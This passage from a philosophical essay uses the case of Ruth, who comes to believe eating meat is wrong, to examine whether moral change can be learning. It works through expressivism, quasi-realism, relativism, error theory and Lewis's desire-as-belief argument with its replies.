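| **Farm animals suffer severely** | Wrong | Permissible |
| **Farm animals don't suffer severely** | Permissible | Permissible |

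Learning facts rules out rows. The Ruth who doubted that animals suffer had already ruled out the right-hand column. When she learned that they do, she ruled out the bottom row, which left only the cell in which eating meat is wrong. The original Ruth had ruled out the bottom row years ago. If she was undecided about the norms, she could reach the same cell by ruling out the right-hand column.

Supervenience causes no difficulty here, because each system of norms gives the same verdict on any two cases with the same facts. But someone who knows all the facts may still be undecided between several systems.

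The table can also represent thoughts that mix facts and norms. "If farm animals suffer severely, eating them is wrong" rules out only the top right-hand cell. Someone who accepts this and then learns that they do is left with "wrong", so her inference is valid in the model. Expressivists have notoriously struggled to explain such inferences, because a person who says "if eating meat is wrong" isn't yet condemning anything.

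Ruth, though, already thought that eating meat was fine, so she had ruled out the left-hand column and had only the top right-hand cell left. To change her mind, she had to allow the possibilities in the left-hand column again before she could rule out the right-hand one. Her change of mind did not simply leave her with fewer possibilities than before. People revise factual beliefs in the same way, for example when they find the butcher's open after being sure it was shut.

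#### Norms or hypotheses

Gibbard later replaced systems of norms with "hyperplans", plans for what to do in every possible situation. Expressivists then need to explain what makes it true that Ruth's state of mind excludes one plan and not another. Yalcin thinks they can do this in broadly the way that functionalists explain the content of beliefs, by the part a state plays in a person's mental life. Ruth might count as having ruled out the right-hand column if she avoids bacon, feels guilty when she does eat it, and objects to her neighbour's roast.

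In *Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) argues that Gibbard solves some of expressivism's problems only by, in effect, giving it up. The suspicion is understandable, because Bradley and List use the same kind of pairs to defend the theory that desires are beliefs about what is good. The second member of their pairs stands for a way the moral facts might be, while in Gibbard's it stands for norms that someone might accept. We can't tell from the table which of these Ruth has ruled out. If Yalcin is right, we have to look at what her state of mind does, and a cognitivist may well expect a moral belief to do the same things.

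Ruling out a column is not always learning either. A blow to the head could leave Ruth with one column, just as it could leave her with one row. Losing a row this way would teach her nothing, because the blow would have removed the same row whatever farms were like. Cognitivists can give the same explanation for columns if one system of norms is correct, but expressivists need another way to distinguish progress from mere change.

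### Improvement without moral facts

Charles Stevenson, one of the first expressivists, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people who disagree about whether pigs feel pain disagree in belief. If they agree about all the facts, but one wants the canteen to serve pork and the other wants it not to, they disagree in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Stevenson's theory to show that people can really disagree about morality even if their moral views are neither true nor false.

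By this distinction, Ruth disagrees with her earlier self in attitude but not in belief, which doesn't by itself make her new attitude better. Stevenson thought that reasons support an attitude mainly by changing beliefs, and that people who agree about the facts may have to rely on persuasion, such as calling the bacon "a slice of dead pig". If Ruth's friends won her over that way, Stevenson could explain her new attitude without finding any sense in which she now knows better.

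#### Blackburn on error

Simon Blackburn wanted expressivists to be able to speak of moral truth, knowledge and error as other people do, and called his project quasi-realism. On his view, someone who says it is true that eating meat is wrong is condemning it, just as they would be if they said only that it is wrong. If we say that Ruth has learned that eating meat is wrong, we condemn it ourselves and also approve of how she came to condemn it. A neighbour who sees nothing wrong with eating meat will say only that she has come to think it is wrong.

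Ruth can condemn eating meat and still wonder whether she is mistaken, which is different from wondering whether she condemns it. According to Blackburn, she is wondering whether her view would survive improvements such as more information, imagination, sympathy or consistency. On this account, she can also call her old view a mistake, because she gave it up when she finally thought about the sow.

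Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, accepts that this account covers many of our worries about moral error but argues that it fails for the most fundamental errors. His objection goes roughly as follows:

1. Call a person's view stable if no improvement would lead her to give it up.
2. On Blackburn's account, when Ruth thinks that she may be mistaken, she thinks that some improvement would lead her to give up her view.
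3. So she can't coherently think that one of her own views is both stable and mistaken.
4. But she can think this about her neighbour. She can imagine him still approving of crates after every improvement, and condemn his view anyway.

Ruth would therefore have to think, before examining any of her views, that she cannot make a kind of error that other people can, which is an odd thing to know about oneself.

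Blackburn replied that a quasi-realist doesn't have to accept any such immunity. "If I would condemn eating meat after every improvement, then eating meat is wrong" is not true by definition. On his theory, Ruth would be taking a moral stance if she said it, and a conceited one, because she would be expressing complete trust in her own sensibility. She can decline to say it, since she knows her neighbour might begin with attitudes so bad that no improvement would correct them, and she has no special reason to think she began with better ones.

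This is a good reason for Ruth to be modest, but Sebastian Köhler argued that Egan's challenge arises again. If Ruth thinks that no improvement would change her view, we still need to know what she is thinking when she adds that it may be mistaken. Some quasi-realists answer that Ruth might expect that no improvement *would* change her mind and still think that one *could*. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) instead treats smugness as a vice. A person can then be humble on moral grounds, so an expressivist has as much reason as anyone to be humble about her deepest values.

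Egan's objection concerns stable views, and Ruth's old view of meat wasn't stable. Blackburn's larger difficulty in her case is saying which changes are improvements. Ruth's cousin Clara gave up vegetarianism after a year on a pig farm, and thinks the year improved her. Blackburn would say, correctly, that calling either change an improvement is making another moral judgement. Cognitivists also need moral judgement to decide which cousin learned something, but they think there is a fact that would make one answer correct whatever anyone's attitudes were. Blackburn is willing to say that crates would be wrong even if everybody approved of them, but he thinks this just expresses another attitude, directed at the people who would approve.

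### What relativists and error theorists can say about Ruth

Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, such as a culture's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version on which someone from a society that requires women to veil their faces expresses knowledge of what her culture accepts when she says that veiling is right. A foreigner who says that veiling isn't required may also express knowledge of what his own culture accepts. If the relevant standard for Ruth is her society's, and most people there approve of eating meat, she used to know that eating meat was permissible and has now lost that knowledge. Her new view could be right if the standard were that of her vegetarian friends. Some relativists formulate their view so that people can criticise their own culture, for example by appealing to other standards it accepts. Ruth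 could then point out that her society already condemns cruelty to dogs.

If the standard is the speaker's own, Ruth was right both times. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) discusses the theory G. E. Moore called subjectivism, on which a person who says something is good means that she approves of it. Last year Ruth correctly reported her approval, and now she correctly reports her disapproval. She could have learned only about her own feelings, not about meat.

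Moore objected that on such theories people who seem to disagree are only talking about different things. Ruth would have the same trouble disagreeing with her earlier self, although she thinks she has found out that she was mistaken. Hájek and Pettit don't consider the objection decisive. Suppose speakers assume that their minds work alike, so that if their attitudes differ, someone must have relied on poor information or a faulty process. Comparing attitudes would then be useful, and people who report different ones would in a sense disagree. Ruth could treat the difference between her two attitudes as a sign that her thinking had gone wrong at one time or the other. This works only as far as the assumption is true. If two people could form opposite attitudes to crates without either going wrong, the difference between their attitudes would not be a sign of a fault.

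Hájek and Pettit also suggest that expressivists arguably must accept a view very close to subjectivism, because a person who sincerely calls something good must believe she approves of it. An expressivist can answer that someone who cries "Ouch!" also believes she is in pain but isn't reporting that belief.

Error theorists agree with cognitivists that Ruth has a moral belief, but think nothing has the properties that such beliefs attribute to things. J. L. Mackie argued that a moral fact would by its nature require people to act in certain ways, and that this would make it very unlike anything scientists study. If he was right, it is false that eating meat is wrong. Error theorists usually think that Ruth's earlier view was also a mistake, because calling eating meat "morally permissible" suggests that there is a moral standard which it meets.

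On this view, she may still have learned something else, such as how confinement feels or which of her concerns conflict. An error theorist could even be glad that she changed, if he dislikes animals' suffering as much as she does, but he can't say she learned that eating meat is wrong.

### Moral knowledge and motivation

When Ruth changed her view, she also became less willing to buy bacon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument, based on Hume, that knowledge could not have had this effect:

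1. If moral knowledge is possible, some moral judgements can be true.
2. Moral judgements necessarily give a person some motivation by themselves, even if she had no suitable desire before.
3. True judgements can never motivate anyone by themselves.
4. So moral knowledge is impossible.

Someone who accepts moral knowledge has to reject the second or third premise. Those who reject the second can say that Ruth learned that eating meat was wrong and avoided it because she already wanted to avoid doing wrong. Those who reject the third can say that the new belief gave Ruth a new desire. David Lewis used decision theory to attack a precise version of this last view.

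Lewis begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good for him to get the job. An opponent of Hume might say that your belief overcame all your desires. Lewis answers that people can be moved by cold desires, like wanting to hire the best candidate, as well as by warm ones, like wanting Neiss as a colleague. Ruth might similarly have a warm desire for bacon and a cold desire not to wrong pigs.

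#### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Suppose instead that desiring something just is believing that it would be good. For any proposition A, let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A would be good. If V measures how much a person values A on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her probability, the thesis that Lewis calls desire as belief is

V(A) = P(A°)

If this were true, it would be easy to explain how Ruth could learn a moral truth and want different things as a result, because her new belief would be her new desire. Lewis argued that it leads to a contradiction:

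1. The thesis should hold both before and after a person learns something. So if she learns A, the value she gives to A becomes P(A° | A).
2. Learning that A is true shouldn't change how much she values A. This is the invariance requirement. Lewis defends it on the ground that the value of A is an average of the values of the worlds in which A is true. Each world already includes a specification of what is good there, so she doesn't need to consult her own moral opinions to value it.
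3. It follows that P(A° | A) = P(A°), so A and A° have to be probabilistically independent.
4. But a person can learn things that make them dependent.

Let A be the proposition that Ruth's canteen will stop serving meat. She gives it a probability of ½, and she also gives a probability of ½ to its being good if the canteen does so. The two are independent, so each combination has a probability of ¼. Then a friend whom she trusts completely tells her, "Either the canteen will stop serving meat, or it would be good if it did." She can rule out one combination, and each of the other three now has a probability of ⅓:

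| | It would be good | It wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| **The canteen stops serving meat** | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| **It goes on serving meat** | ⅓ | 0 |

The probability that stopping would be good is now ⅔, so by desire as belief she values it at ⅔. She then learns that the canteen will stop. The probability that stopping is good falls to ½, so the value she gives it has to fall too, which the invariance requirement rules out.

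Graham Oddie didn't think Lewis's argument was sound, but he thought that if it were, it would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* gave a further proof against the desire-as-belief thesis. But defenders of moral knowledge have several ways to reply.

#### Wanting what is better

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that nobody needed to accept desire as belief. A rational person should desire a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which depends on how good it might be as well as how likely it is to be good. Suppose that one reform will certainly improve pigs' lives by 1 unit, and another has a 0.9 chance of improving them by 100 and otherwise does nothing. Under desire as belief, Ruth should value the first at 1 and the second at 0.9. But their expected goodness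 is 1 and 90, so she would be foolish to want the first more.

Broome points out that his thesis is consistent with decision theory and that both followers of Hume and their opponents can accept it. For that reason, the thesis doesn't settle whether Ruth's desires depend on her beliefs about the good or whether her idea of the good depends on her desires.

#### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but point out that they depend on A° being one fixed proposition. In Lewis's thesis, each A has a single A° whose probability matches the value of A in every possible state of mind. Hájek and Pettit propose instead that each state of mind has an A° whose probability matches the value of A, and that this may be a different proposition when the person's state of mind changes. If "good" means "I approve of it", for example, Ruth's words express a different proposition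 whenever her attitudes change. The proofs don't apply to this version, because the proposition whose probability fell from ⅔ to ½ may no longer be the one that states what is good.

Lewis had anticipated this and thought the victory too easy, since nothing about such a shifting proposition would make us call it objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory. But their answer does little to help someone who wants to show that Ruth learned something about meat. If her belief fits her desire only because the content of the belief changes with her state of mind, we can't infer from the fit that she discovered anything.

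The word "right" is a more promising example. Suppose a doctor doesn't know which of two drugs will cure her patient and which will kill him, but has a third that will certainly help a little. Many philosophers think the third is the right option for her, because it has the highest expected goodness given her own probabilities. If she then learns from a test which drug is the cure, giving that drug becomes right. So what is right for her depends on her state of mind, even though her patient's recovery is good whatever she thinks. Her belief about what is right could then match her desire without goodness depending on anyone's attitudes, and she could still be mistaken about what is good.

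#### Treating goodness as conditional

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the canteen table is drawn wrongly. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that its opposite would be, so by desire as belief H has a value of 1 and its opposite a value of 0. The average value of how things might turn out is therefore

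1 × P(H) + 0 × P(not H) = P(H)

If Ruth learns A, this average becomes P(H | A), which must now also be the value of A. Campbell concludes that P(A°) = P(H | A). On this view, when Ruth judges how likely it is that A would be good, she already supposes that A is true. Learning A then doesn't change that judgment, so A and A° can't be related as they are in the table.

This reply conflicts with an earlier argument by Lewis, who tried to prove that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. A° would have to be such a proposition. Campbell answers that philosophers still dispute the proof and that it would be a different argument against desire as belief. Both points are fair, but his defence then works only if Lewis was also wrong about conditionals.

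#### Giving up invariance

Bradley and List agree that the following three claims can't all be true:

- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is good.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for A.
- A and "A is good" are sometimes correlated.

They recommend that defenders of desire as belief give up either the second claim or the third. To see how someone could give up the third, we can put probabilities on Gibbard's table, treating the columns now as hypotheses about the moral facts. Bradley and List suppose that the probability of each cell is the probability of its row multiplied by that of its column:

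P(world, norms) = P(world) × P(norms)

If Ruth is 95 per cent sure that farm animals suffer severely and gives the forbidding norms a probability of only 0.1, her probability that eating meat is wrong is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. If she visits a farm and becomes certain that the animals suffer, it rises only to 0.1, because the probabilities of the norms (the columns) don't change. Whether eating meat is wrong depends on the non-moral facts (the row) as well as the norms, so Bradley and List think desire as belief is most plausible for situations whose non-moral details are completely specified. For those situations, non-moral information never makes A and A° dependent. The problem in the canteen example arose because the friend's remark combined a fact about the canteen with a claim about what was good.

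If A and A° are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason to insist on invariance. The friend's remark made Ruth more confident that stopping would be good, but only because the canteen might not stop. Once she knows it will, the extra confidence has no basis, and she can reasonably want it a little less. Their own example is an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres, and who therefore hopes that athletic excellence depends more on jumping. If she learned she would run very well, she might hope the opposite.

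*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further and argues that invariance contradicts the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. But it also refutes, without assuming invariance, every version of desire as belief that allows only two levels of goodness. Lewis's argument may therefore be unsound even though the simple thesis he attacked is false. Defenders of moral knowledge lose little by abandoning that thesis, since they can still hold that people's beliefs about degrees of goodness shape what they want.

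Ruth's case also gives them a reason to abandon the independence of rows and columns. If no fact about the world could affect her confidence in a system of norms, then the original Ruth should have ignored her stake in approving of meat, and would have had no reason to reconsider after learning about the citalopram in her coffee. Both facts are non-moral, but they bear on how much she should trust the moral judgements she made under those influences.
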